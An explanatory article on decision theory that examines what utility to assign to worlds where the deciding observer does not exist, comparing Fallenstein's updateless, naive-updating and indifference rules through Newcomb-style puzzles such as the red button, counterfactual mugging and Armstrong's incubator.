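# The utility of non-existence and the additive constant in utility functions

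## Utility functions, predictors and worlds without an observer

In decision theory, a utility function assigns every possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The utility of non-existence is the number it assigns to worlds in which the observer making the decision does not exist. Most decisions don't require this number, because the observer exists whatever it chooses, but a few thought experiments do. In one, a very reliable predictor creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent would press a certain button. The agent wakes up in front of the button, knowing all this, and has to decide whether to press it.

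Comparing a world that contains an agent with one that doesn't requires a utility for each. In 2014 the researcher Benja Fallenstein argued that setting the utility of non-existence to zero matters when an agent's own choice determines whether it exists, because the number then affects what the agent does. Zero can seem a harmless choice because adding a constant to all of a utility function's values doesn't change its meaning, so one can always shift the scale to put non-existence at zero. Fallenstein could find nothing in ordinary ideas about learning from evidence that the number corresponds to.

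### What a utility function leaves open

Suppose a person choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order can represent this ranking, such as 1, 2 and 3 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, or 1, 2 and 300. But the two sets imply different attitudes to risk. With the first, a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff averages 2, exactly as good as Bangkok. With the second, it averages 150.5, far better than Bangkok.

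Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used preferences over lotteries to determine the numbers. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson explain the method with the holiday example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The traveller compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a ticket that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until the traveller is indifferent between them. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

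The calculation behind this is expected utility: multiply the utility of each prize by its probability and add up the results. For a lottery L with prizes o₁, o₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

EU(L) = p₁ · u(o₁) + p₂ · u(o₂) + …

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this formula exactly when they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can rank any two lotteries, ties included.
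- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a lottery, and leaving the rest alone, never makes the lottery worse.

All four have critics. Continuity looks doubtful when one of the prizes is death, since many people think that no chance of dying, however small, is worth $10. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. (So the standard theory is quite used to outcomes in which the agent dies. Death after a choice is a different thing from there being nobody to make the choice, and the difference will matter below.)

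The second half of the theorem concerns uniqueness. In the holiday example, the choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. Steele and Stefánsson also try 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, which puts Bangkok at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Once those two numbers are chosen, the traveller's preferences fix all the others. In general, if u and u′ both represent the same preferences over lotteries, then u′ = a · u + b for some positive number a and some number b. The multiplier a sets the size of the unit, and the additive constant b, written as c in the rest of the discussion, sets where zero falls.

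We can see why the constant makes no difference by having the traveller choose either a certain trip to Bangkok or a ticket with a 9/10 chance of Cardiff and a 1/10 chance of Amsterdam.

| | Original utilities | 10 added to everything | 10 added to Bangkok and Cardiff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.75 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| The ticket | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
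| Better choice | the ticket | the ticket | Bangkok |

In the first two columns of numbers, the ticket's expected utility is higher by 0.15. Adding a constant c (here 10) to the utility of every prize adds c to the expected utility of every lottery, because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one: p₁ · (u(o₁) + c) + p₂ · (u(o₂) + c) = EU(L) + c · (p₁ + p₂) = EU(L) + c. The ranking of the options therefore stays the same.

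Adding a constant preserves the traveller's preferences only if it is added to every outcome. In the last column, Amsterdam gets no addition. The ticket leads to Amsterdam one time in ten, so its expected utility rises by only 9 points while Bangkok's rises by 10, and the traveller now chooses Bangkok over the ticket. The new utilities represent different preferences, with Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff and Amsterdam far worse than both.

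Zero on a utility scale is therefore a movable point chosen for convenience, a bit like zero on the Celsius scale. Utilities of 1 for Cardiff and 0.75 for Bangkok don't make Cardiff "a third better", because adding 10 to both changes the ratio to 11 to 10.75. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that an option has no absolute utility without further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* give one example, the assumption that a rational agent's preferences include a "privileged zero-utility option". Someone would have to argue for this, and ratios of distances from that option would then be meaningful. The four conditions don't give non-existence that position, though it may look like a natural candidate, so an agent that assigns it zero for convenience has made no claim about what not existing is worth.

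### Omega and the coin

The predictor in the button case comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. In the short version in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), an agent gets box 1 whatever it does, and may also take box 2, which holds a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has put a large sum in box 1 if and only if it predicted that the agent would not take box 2. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's retelling in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor is Omega, a name still used for such predictors. Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy and has been right in all 100 observed cases.

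*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats the predictor, Omega, as part of the physical world, with no direct view of the future. Omega might measure a participant's height, weight and head size, and perhaps some details of the brain, and infer the rest. On this reading, the prediction matches the choice because both result from the same facts about the agent, not because the choice changes the prediction retroactively. In the button case there is no agent to measure yet, so Omega would have to work from a design for one.

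The predictor also doesn't need to be perfect. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) analyses a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000 and a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Judged in advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 on average, and taking both is worth $251,000.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) poses a second puzzle, which shows more clearly a conflict that is only partly visible in Newcomb's problem. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have given it the $100 on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega, which never lies, explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

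The puzzle is small enough to serve as a model for the formal vocabulary that Fallenstein's argument needs.

A *world*, written ω, is one way for everything outside the agent's control to turn out. Here there are two, heads and tails. The *prior probability* P(ω) is how likely the world is before the agent has taken any evidence into account: 1/2 each. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that says what to do in each situation the agent might face. The agent here can face only one situation that calls for a decision, Omega's request, so there are two policies, paying and refusing. A world and a policy together settle the outcome, and so its utility u(ω, π). The expected utility of a policy by the prior is

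E[u] = the sum, over all worlds ω, of P(ω) · u(ω, π).

Leonard Savage had set up decision theory in much this way in 1954. An act in his theory assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. Savage's utilities are unique in the same sense as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so the additive constant is also arbitrary.

If utility equals money, paying is worth ½ · (−100) + ½ · 10,000 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth $0, so before the toss anyone would want to be an agent that pays.

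But the agent decides after the toss, when it has evidence about the result. In *Bayesian updating*, the standard rule for taking account of evidence, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each world by the probability of getting this evidence in that world, then rescales the results to sum to one. Omega's request has probability 0 in the heads world and 1 in the tails world, so after updating, tails is certain. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent should keep the money.

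In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Fallenstein favor the first calculation. They call a theory "updateless" if it picks a policy before looking at the evidence, and they argue that such a theory is more flexible. An agent that chooses among policies can always behave as though it had updated, if that is the best policy, but an agent that updates first cannot always behave as though it had chosen a policy. They conclude that the policy-chooser does better whenever the two behave differently. That is true if results are judged from before the toss. But an agent that has seen tails and pays is $100 poorer and gets nothing in return, and Nesov ends his own statement of the puzzle by asking whether a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

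### The observer who is deciding

These terms don't specify in which worlds anyone is making the decision. If the coin lands heads, for example, Omega asks nobody for $100. Fallenstein therefore added the existence function m. For each world ω and policy π, m(ω, π) is 1 if the observer making the decision exists in that world when the agent follows that policy, and 0 if not.

The value of m depends on whether a particular observer exists, not on whether the person is alive. In the heads world of Nesov's puzzle, the person is alive and well, and quite possibly $10,000 richer, but m is 0 because the observer who has just heard "tails" and has to answer does not exist there. It is also 0 for someone whose life and memories were identical to that observer's until five seconds ago, when Omega walked past without offering a choice.

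Conversely, an agent that makes its choice and dies a minute later has an m of 1, because death is one of the outcomes of the decision, as in the gamble for $10. So m concerns a single moment of decision and does not address the older philosophical question of whether a whole life can be better or worse for someone than never having lived.

With m available, updating on one's own existence as the deciding observer takes a compact form:

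P(ω, given that the observer exists under π) = P(ω) · m(ω, π) / M(π).

Here m is in effect the probability of finding oneself facing this choice, given the world and the policy, and it plays the same role as the probability of the evidence in ordinary updating. The divisor M(π) is the average of m over all the worlds. It is called the existence probability because it is the prior chance that the deciding observer exists if the agent follows π. In the counterfactual mugging, M is 1/2 for both policies, because Omega asks on tails and stays silent on heads regardless of how the agent would answer. With the button that creates the agent, M depends on the policy. If Omega is right 99 times in 100, M is 0.99 for the policy of pressing the button and 0.01 for the policy of leaving it alone.

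How to treat worlds where m is 0 is a separate question. Of the three decision rules that Fallenstein compared, one keeps these worlds at full value, one excludes them, and one keeps them but counts their value as zero.

### Minds that never run

An obvious objection is that an agent standing in front of a button knows that it exists, so it has no reason to consider worlds in which it doesn't.

Fallenstein's answer relies on an invented creature, the l-zombie ("l" for "logical"), a human being who could have existed but does not. The name plays on the p-zombie of the philosophy of mind, a human body with a working brain that does everything brains do, including making the mouth say "I think, therefore I am", but without conscious experience. An l-zombie is like a computer program that would compute that person's every thought if anything ran it, but nothing ever does, so there is no experience.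 The thoughts it would compute still include "I think, therefore I am" and the conclusion that it must physically exist.

A mind would therefore infer "I exist" from "I am conscious" whether or not it was ever run. Fallenstein provisionally thought the inference was still acceptable for beliefs. If every possible mind reasons this way, the only minds that get it wrong are ones that never run, so every such thought that anyone actually has is true. Rejecting the inference also leads to a conclusion that is hard to accept. Unless the universe is enormous, the great majority of possible human experiences never happen, so a person who rejected it would have to conclude that they are almost certainly an l-zombie.

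An l-zombie's decisions can matter if there is a predictor. Suppose Omega says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on heads, and suppose the prize on heads is a great benefit to humanity instead of $10,000 for the agent. In the green-sky world nobody grew up under a blue sky, so the blue-sky person who now faces Omega's request is an l-zombie there. Omega can still work out what that person would answer and award the prize accordingly. The answer therefore affects people who really exist, even though nobody in their world ever thinks it. If the blue-sky person reasons "I exist, so the coin came up tails, so I should refuse", the l-zombie's program contains the same reasoning, and humanity loses the prize in the green-sky world.

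This requires Omega to make its prediction without running the program. A predictor that simulates the agent in enough detail creates a conscious copy, so the deciding observer exists in both worlds. Some writers prefer to model predictors this way. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses its own coin, then either simulates the agent and acts on the result or decides at random whether to fill the box. An agent facing the boxes then cannot be sure whether it is the original or the simulation, and there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to the two. Fallenstein avoided this problem by stipulating that Omega does not simulate the agent. That may be a strong assumption, since nobody knows how well one could predict a human mind without running something that amounts to that mind.

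Fallenstein also said that there are probably no l-zombies, because the evidence seems to favour a spatially infinite universe, in which every physically possible human brain exists somewhere. Even if that is wrong, every possible mind would exist if there are bubble universes, as in inflationary cosmology, if the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics is right, or if all mathematical structures exist, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed.

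Fallenstein kept the idea for two reasons. First, the evidence is not conclusive. Second, even if every mind exists, some could exist *more* than others, in more places or with greater weight, and l-zombies are the extreme case of this. Fallenstein half-jokingly called this weight "magical reality fluid". On that picture, m would be a quantity instead of a yes or no, and the mind that hears "tails" would have some presence in both worlds. If anything, this strengthens the case for letting its choice count in both.

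One can doubt that any such fluid exists, since everyone would have the same evidence of their own existence with or without it. The arithmetic does not depend on whether it exists. Someone who finds l-zombies incoherent can read m as the chance that anybody faces this choice in a given world under a given policy.

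## Three ways to treat worlds in which one does not exist

Fallenstein's three rules differ only in how they treat worlds where m is 0. The updateless rule counts them in full, the naive updating rule excludes them, and the indifference rule gives each one a utility of zero, which makes zero the utility of non-existence under that rule.

Each rule gives every policy a score, and the agent follows the policy with the highest one. In the counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for $100 on tails and would have paid $10,000 on heads, the scores already come apart:

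| Rule | Score of a policy | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless (SUDT) | E[u] | 4,950 | 0 |
| Naive updating (NBDT) | E[u · m] / E[m] | −100 | 0 |
| Indifference (PBDT) | E[u · m] | −50 | 0 |

The updateless score for paying is the average from before the toss. The heads world has m = 0, so under the indifference rule it adds nothing, and the tails world adds ½ · (−100) = −50. Naive updating divides this total by the existence probability of ½, which gives −100, the loss for an agent certain of tails.

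The abbreviations stand for simple updateless, naive Bayesian and pseudo-Bayesian decision theory. "Simple" distinguishes the first from the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent following Dai's theory has to work out what else would be different if its own algorithm gave a different answer, and according to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, nobody had a fully satisfactory way to formalise that. Fallenstein's version avoids this difficulty because the problem description specifies the outcome of every policy in every world.

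Naive updating is less familiar than it looks. Normally an agent revises its probabilities once and then compares its options using the revised numbers. Under the naive rule, every policy has its own set of revised probabilities, because m and M both depend on π. An agent considering whether to press a button asks how likely each world is given that it exists *and is an agent that presses*. When it turns to the option of leaving the button alone, it starts again with different probabilities. (Fallenstein defined the rule only for problems with a single situation that calls for a decision. The rule also gives no score to a policy under which the observer certainly doesn't exist, since M would then be zero.)

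### When the rules agree

Naive updating and indifference rank policies in the same order whenever M(π) is the same for every policy. To prove it, call the shared value M. It is positive, or there would be nobody to decide. Then for every policy π,

naive score of π = E[u · m] / M = (indifference score of π) / M.

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number can't change their order, so both rules pick the same policy. In the mugging, the naive scores are twice the indifference scores.

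The proof holds even if the observer exists in different worlds under the two policies, as long as those worlds have the same total prior probability. If the totals differ, the rules can disagree, because naive updating averages over the worlds where the observer exists, while indifference sums over them.

To bring in the updateless rule, one can split its score according to whether the observer exists:

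E[u] = E[u · m] + E[u · (1 − m)].

Here E[u · m] is the indifference score, and E[u · (1 − m)] is the contribution of the worlds without the observer. Most decisions don't change the second term. For example, a commuter sees dark clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. On a clear morning, the observer who has just seen clouds does not exist, and a policy for cloudy mornings has no effect. The second term is therefore the same whether or not the policy is to carry the umbrella. M is also the same, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether there are clouds. All three rules then give the same advice. As Fallenstein put it, an agent that never updates behaves exactly as if it had updated when all influence is causal.

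### The red button

Fallenstein's main evidence against naive updating is a case in which the remainder does change. A person wakes up in 2100, and Omega explains that it abducted them in 2014 and kept them in suspension. Humanity is by now either flourishing (FOOM) or extinct (DOOM). Omega gives the person a button only if FOOM has happened and it predicts that they will press it, or DOOM has happened and it predicts that they won't. Otherwise it would have woken them at the same moment without giving them a button.

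Pressing does nothing for humanity and leaves whoever presses worse off. In the original, that person and some friends would die slowly and painfully. A reader objected that the horror served no purpose, and Fallenstein agreed that losing a dollar would have made the point just as well.

The person is alive in every version of events, so m again concerns a particular observer, the one who is holding the button. Suppose that FOOM and DOOM are equally likely, that Omega predicts wrongly 1% of the time, that humanity's survival is worth 1000 and that pressing costs 1. There are four worlds:

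| World | Prior probability | If the policy is to press | If the policy is to leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOOM, Omega right | 0.495 | button, utility 999 | no button, utility 1000 |
| FOOM, Omega wrong | 0.005 | no button, utility 1000 | button, utility 1000 |
| DOOM, Omega right | 0.495 | no button, utility 0 | button, utility 0 |
| DOOM, Omega wrong | 0.005 | button, utility −1 | no button, utility 0 |

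The updateless rule uses every row. Pressing scores 0.495 · 999 + 0.005 · 1000 − 0.005 · 1 = 499.5, and not pressing scores 500. The half-point gap is the 1 point lost by pressing multiplied by the ½ chance of getting a button.

The indifference rule uses only the cells with a button. This gives 0.495 · 999 − 0.005 · 1 = 494.5 for pressing and 0.005 · 1000 = 5 for leaving. Under either policy, the cells with a button have a combined probability of ½, so M is ½ and naive updating doubles both scores, to 989 and 10. Pressing therefore scores much higher under both rules.

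Naive updating can recommend pressing even when Omega is a poor predictor or the stakes are small. If Omega is right only 50.1% of the time, naive updating scores pressing at 0.501 · 1000 − 1 = 500 and leaving at 499. If Omega is right 99% of the time, naive updating recommends pressing as long as survival is worth more than about 1.02 times the utility lost by pressing.

### Good news without influence

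In an imagined set of a thousand separate humanities, half are flourishing and half are extinct, and Omega wakes one person from each. If all thousand people would press a button when given one, Omega hands out 500 buttons, 495 of them in flourishing worlds. If none of them would press, Omega also hands out 500 buttons, but 495 are in extinct worlds. Among people holding a button, pressers are much better off. Across all thousand humanities, 500 flourish in both cases, and the pressers also bear the loss from 500 presses.

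A person's policy affects where buttons turn up, and naive updating treats this as an effect on humanity. It scores pressing with a 99% chance of FOOM and leaving with a 1% chance, although the prior chance is 50% for everybody. It also leaves out the flourishing worlds in which a non-presser wakes up and gets no button. Under the updateless calculation, leaving gets 495 of its total score of 500 from worlds without a button, while pressing gets only 5 of its 499.5 from such worlds.

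The indifference rule gives the same advice for a different reason. It keeps the chance of FOOM at 50% throughout, so it does not imply that the agent can change humanity's fate. But it counts humanity's survival only in worlds where the observer with the button exists, and pressing the button moves that observer from worlds where humanity dies out to worlds where it flourishes. This raises the score as much as saving everybody would. Fallenstein regarded this as the same fault, a belief in "anthropic superpowers", and doubted that anyone cares about humanity in this way.

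The zero that the indifference rule gives to non-existence is not to blame for this. Since M is ½ for both policies, any other number would raise or lower both scores equally. The objection from illusory influence is therefore separate from Fallenstein's objection about the additive constant. (The even odds are what keep M constant here. If the prior chance of FOOM were 90%, M would be 0.892 for pressing and 0.108 for leaving, and the constant would matter as well. Naive updating would still recommend pressing, by about 998 to 83.)

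The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an apparent power of this kind earlier, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*. He imagines an Adam who is tired of hunting. Adam and Eve firmly intend to have a child, and through it billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The prior chance of a deer is one in ten thousand. But suppose Adam reasons as if he were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. He is then certain to be among the first two people if only two ever live, but has a chance below one in a billion if billions follow. After he updates on being one of the first two, the odds favour the deer by about 100,000 to 1, so he concludes that he need not hunt.

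Bostrom argues that Adam's intention would be a sign of the deer but not a cause of it, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. A high probability of a deer, given the intention, doesn't make it true that a deer would have come if Adam had formed the intention. The same reasoning applies well to the button. Given that the observer exists and presses, the probability of FOOM is 0.99, but in a dead world it is false that humanity would have survived if the person had been a presser.

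The cases differ in that Bostrom thought Adam, however rational, would be mistaken and no deer would come, whereas someone who presses the red button and infers that humanity is flourishing will be right 99 times in 100. Their belief is fine, and the mistake is to compare policies by the beliefs that go with them. Bostrom's distinction can't correct a rule that does this, because the rule's formula doesn't include what would have happened otherwise. He accepted something similar about a case in which a world government resolves to found many space colonies if a gamma-ray burst occurs. If the burst is bad enough, he wrote, non-causal decision theories would recommend the plan as a way of avoiding the burst.

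### Paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein used the same either-or arrangement to extract money. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an artificial agent that trades shares sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse, the researcher sends the agent a message asking for $100 million.

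Suppose that, once the message has arrived, the agent compares its options by the loss each would indicate. Paying indicates a loss of $100 million and refusing indicates a loss of $150 million, so the agent pays. But paying can't undo a scandal, and an agent that would pay becomes a target in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal. Before any message arrives, the expected loss is $100.2 million for an agent that would pay and $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

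Here M differs between the two policies. An agent that pays receives the message with probability 0.996, and an agent that refuses receives it with probability 0.004. Under naive updating the agent should pay, because paying scores −100 and refusing scores −150. Under the indifference rule it should refuse, because paying scores −99.6 and refusing scores −0.6, but this result depends on where the agent sets the zero of its utility function.

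Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, retell the story with a letter about termites. A homeowner has heard a rumour of an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000, and the letter asks her for $1,000. Her policy affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites, so they conclude that she should refuse.

They also show that more self-knowledge wouldn't help. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them, recommends paying. Some of its defenders argue that an agent who knows its own inclinations well enough will stop treating its actions as new information. In the termite case, though, an evidential agent pays even if it already knows it will pay. Self-knowledge can't help naive updating either, because the formula doesn't include how likely the agent is to follow each policy.

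Updating alone doesn't produce the mistake. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, also recommends refusing in the termite case, because whether there are termites is settled before the homeowner decides. For the same reason, it recommends not pressing the red button. Whatever probability p the person holding it gives to FOOM, pressing is worth 1000p − 1 and not pressing is worth 1000p. But an agent that reasons like this also treats the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem as fixed, and takes both boxes. Fallenstein wanted a form of updating that would work for agents whose policies can matter through a prediction, which rules out holding everything in the past fixed.

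### The case for pressing

One commenter on Fallenstein's argument still thought that pressing was correct, at least for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The two cases are alike in that the predictor has already acted and people who accept a small loss nearly always find themselves in the better situation.

The reply was to ask which policy one should commit to before the scenario begins. Committing to take one box causes Omega to fill it, but committing to press the button does not affect whether humanity survives. It does change the circumstances in which Omega hands over the button, and it leads to the loss.

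Yudkowsky and Soares apply this test to an older puzzle, the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. They imagine offering a causal decision theorist a binding commitment in each problem. She would gladly commit to taking one box before the predictor makes its prediction, because that raises her chance of getting $1,000,000. She would turn down a commitment not to smoke, because it would not change her chance of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to the fact that the predictor's correlation with her choice comes from modelling her decision, while the lesion's does not.

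The red button problem combines the two. Omega's prediction determines only who gets a button, and humanity's fate is as independent of the choice as the cancer is in the lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion problem badly confused because, if everyone in a population reasoned evidentially, nobody would smoke, and the correlation meant to deter them would disappear. The red button is a better test case in this respect, because Omega's rule for handing out buttons preserves the correlation however people reason.

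A person who would refuse Omega the $100 can also refuse to press the button, because in each of the four worlds in the table, not pressing is at least as good as pressing, and in two of them it is better. No prior probabilities could therefore put pressing ahead. A defender of pressing could object that the test favors the updateless rule, since both judge a policy from before the evidence arrives. That objection has some merit in the counterfactual mugging, where an agent that sees tails and pays ends up $100 poorer, but much less here.

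Such comparisons depend on what one holds fixed, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn that every decision theory has its own notion of one option dominating another. The facts held fixed here are humanity's fate and whether Omega makes a mistake, both of which are independent of the choice in the problem as described.

### A patch

Naive updating may go wrong only because it excludes different worlds for different policies. Fallenstein considered fixing this by excluding a world only if no available policy puts the observer in it. All policies would then share one set of revised probabilities.

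The patched rule works for the red button. Each of the four worlds contains a button under at least one of the two policies, so all four are kept, and the rule gives the updateless scores of 499.5 and 500. In the counterfactual mugging, the rule still behaves like ordinary updating. Omega asks for nothing on heads under either policy, so the heads world is excluded and the agent keeps its $100. Someone who wants both to leave the button alone and to refuse to pay Omega might find this attractive.

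Fallenstein called the idea ad hoc, because the result could depend on which actions one counts as possible. In a variant of the mugging, adding an option that the agent would never take reverses its choice between paying and refusing. The agent can now also burn the $100, and Omega never errs. On tails, Omega asks everyone for the money. On heads, it asks only those who it predicts would burn the note. It explains these rules without revealing how the coin landed. No sensible agent would burn the money, but a policy of burning it would put the observer in the heads world, so the patched rule has to keep that world. This raises the average value of paying from −$100 to $4,950, and the agent hands over the money. Yet it has learned nothing new about the coin, since it wouldn't burn the money and so would still be asked only on tails.

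## When non-existence can be set to zero

Among Fallenstein's three rules, only the indifference rule gives the same utility to every world without the observer, and the number it uses is zero. A short argument suggests that this choice involves no loss of generality:

1. Adding the same number to every value of a utility function doesn't change what the function means.
2. Under the indifference rule, all worlds without the deciding observer have the same utility. Call it k.
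3. Subtracting k from every value therefore gives a utility function with the same meaning, in which non-existence has a utility of zero.
4. So the utility of non-existence may as well be zero.

Step 1 is the uniqueness half of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Step 2 is a strong stipulation. In the red button case, humanity flourishes in some of the worlds without a button and is extinct in others. These worlds have utilities of 1000 and 0 respectively, so subtracting a constant cannot make both zero. The indifference rule replaces both utilities with one number, and step 3 then follows from step 1.

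The mistake is in step 4, which has two readings. One can move the whole scale until non-existence is at zero, but it doesn't follow that one can write zero for non-existence and leave the other utilities as they were. Moving the whole scale is a *full shift*, which adds the same number c to every outcome, including those in which the agent doesn't exist. Changing only the number for non-existence has the same effect as a *partial shift*, which adds c only to outcomes in which the agent exists. For example, lowering non-existence by 5 leads to the same preferences as raising everything else by 5. A partial shift reversed the traveller's choice between Bangkok and the ticket, with Amsterdam in the place of non-existence.

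Fallenstein noticed the consequence: the utility functions that go into the indifference rule do change their meaning when one adds a constant to them.

### Where the constant goes

Suppose an agent gives every world without the observer the utility k. Its score for a policy π is then

E[u · m + k · (1 − m)] = E[u · m] + k − k · E[m] = k + E[(u − k) · m].

The k at the front is the same for every policy, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest is the indifference rule's formula with u − k in place of u. An agent may therefore set the utility of non-existence to zero as long as it also subtracts k from every other utility. The other utilities then reflect the value of k.

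A full shift by c raises both u and k, so u − k stays the same and every score rises by c. A partial shift raises u but not k, and the score of π rises by c · M(π), where M(π) is the existence probability. The gap between two policies π₁ and π₂ then changes by

c · (M(π₁) − M(π₂)).

If M is the same for every policy, no partial shift can change any gap, and the zero is harmless. If M differs between two policies, a large enough c puts one of them ahead, and a large enough c in the opposite direction puts the other ahead. So the zero is harmless, for every scale one might have started with, exactly when all the available policies have the same M. (This is also the condition under which the indifference rule and naive updating always agree.)

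The share-trading agent in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how easily things can go wrong. It gets a message asking for $100 million and would lose $150 million in a scandal. Suppose its utility is money, in millions of dollars, and it follows the indifference rule. It can record either its losses or its total assets, which started at $500 million.

| | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Utility on receiving the message, in losses | −100 | −150 |
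| Utility on receiving the message, in assets | 400 | 350 |
| Existence probability M | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Indifference score, in losses | −99.6 | −0.6 |
| Indifference score, in assets | 398.4 | 1.4 |

The agent refuses to pay if it counts losses but pays if it counts assets, even though both describe the same money. Switching from losses to assets moves the gap by 496, which is 500 times the difference in M. Assigning zero to worlds without the message treats them as worlds where nothing was lost on the loss scale, but as worlds where the agent is bankrupt on the asset scale, and the agent will pay a great deal to avoid bankruptcy.

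Setting the two scores equal gives the value of k at which the choice flips:

k = (E[u · m] under π₁ − E[u · m] under π₂) / (M(π₁) − M(π₂)).

Here that is −99 / 0.992, or about −99.8, so the agent pays if it regards never getting the message as worse than losing $99.8 million.

Some choices hold across a wide range of values for non-existence even when M differs between the options. In the red button case with a 90% prior chance that humanity flourishes, M is far higher for pressing than for leaving the button alone, but the break-even k is about 1,124. The best outcome in that example, humanity's survival, is worth 1000, so the agent would leave the button alone only if it valued its own absence more than that outcome.

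The quantity u − k is also more or less the only one that could do this job. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) looked for a measure of how much value x adds once y is given, using only A, the utility of x and y together, and B, the utility of y alone. Moving the zero of the scale must not change the measure, and stretching the scale must stretch the measure by the same factor. Vassend also assumed that the measure increases with A and is smooth near the origin. Only A − B and its positive multiples meet these conditions. Moving the zero to B shows that the measure depends only on A − B, and the stretching condition and smoothness then make it proportional to A − B.

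Vassend writes about how value should follow causal structure, and the theorem doesn't determine what existing is worth. But if B is the utility of non-existence, u − k passes the test. The product u · m fails it, because adding c to every utility changes the product by c · m.

### The same shift under the other rules

Adding a constant to u has no effect on the choices that the other two rules recommend:

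| Rule | Score after adding c to every value of u | Change in the gap between two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless | E[u] + c | none |
| Naive updating | E[u · m] / E[m] + c | none |
| Indifference | E[u · m] + c · M(π) | c · (M(π₁) − M(π₂)) |

The weights sum to one under the updateless rule, and also under naive updating because it divides by E[m], so adding a constant to the utility function changes both averages by exactly that constant. The indifference rule drops some worlds without rescaling the weights of the rest, so its weights sum to M(π), and adding a constant changes its result by only M(π) times that constant.

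A partial shift, by contrast, would also alter an updateless agent's choices, by the same c · (M(π₁) − M(π₂)), because it changes the agent's preferences about worlds that the updateless rule counts. But an updateless agent would not make such a shift by accident, because its utility function already covers the worlds without the observer, so there is no missing value to set to zero for convenience. Even a partial shift does not affect naive updating, which never uses the value of those worlds.

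### Jack and Roger

Stuart Armstrong, who has written on decisions by agents that don't know which person they are, reached the same condition through a different puzzle. An incubator machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails, each in a separate room. Nobody knows how the coin landed or how many people there are, and each person may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin came up tails. If utility is money, what is the most each person should pay for the coupon?

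Armstrong took up an answer that two commenters had worked out. Call the two people in the tails world Jack and Roger. On heads, the one person created may be either of them. Jack is selfish and indifferent to what happens in worlds without him, so he gives them all the same constant, C. If the coupon costs £x, his position is:

| World | Prior probability | Jack buys | Jack refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
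| Heads, machine creates Jack | 1/4 | −x | 0 |
| Heads, machine creates Roger | 1/4 | C | C |
| Tails, machine creates both | 1/2 | 1 − x | 0 |

Buying scores ¼C + ½ − ¾x and refusing scores ¼C. The constant C cancels, so Jack buys at any price x below two thirds of a pound. Armstrong remarked that C might as well be zero, which is right in this problem because Jack exists with probability ¾ whether or not he buys.

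He then described a selfish agent that would pay only half the coupon's prize. Jack and Roger are exact copies whose names are just labels, so an agent might reasonably say that a heads world with an identical copy in Room 1 is no different from a heads world with itself in Room 1. For such an agent, −x replaces C in the second row when it buys, and 0 replaces C when it refuses. Buying now scores ½ − x, so the agent buys only if the coupon costs less than 50p. No value of C could have produced this change, because the change requires the value of that world to depend on the purchase, and C is by definition the same whether or not the agent buys.

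Armstrong concluded that "selfish" only partly describes a utility function. The two agents agree about ordinary life, where nobody meets a copy of themselves, and there is no fact about which of them extends ordinary selfishness correctly.

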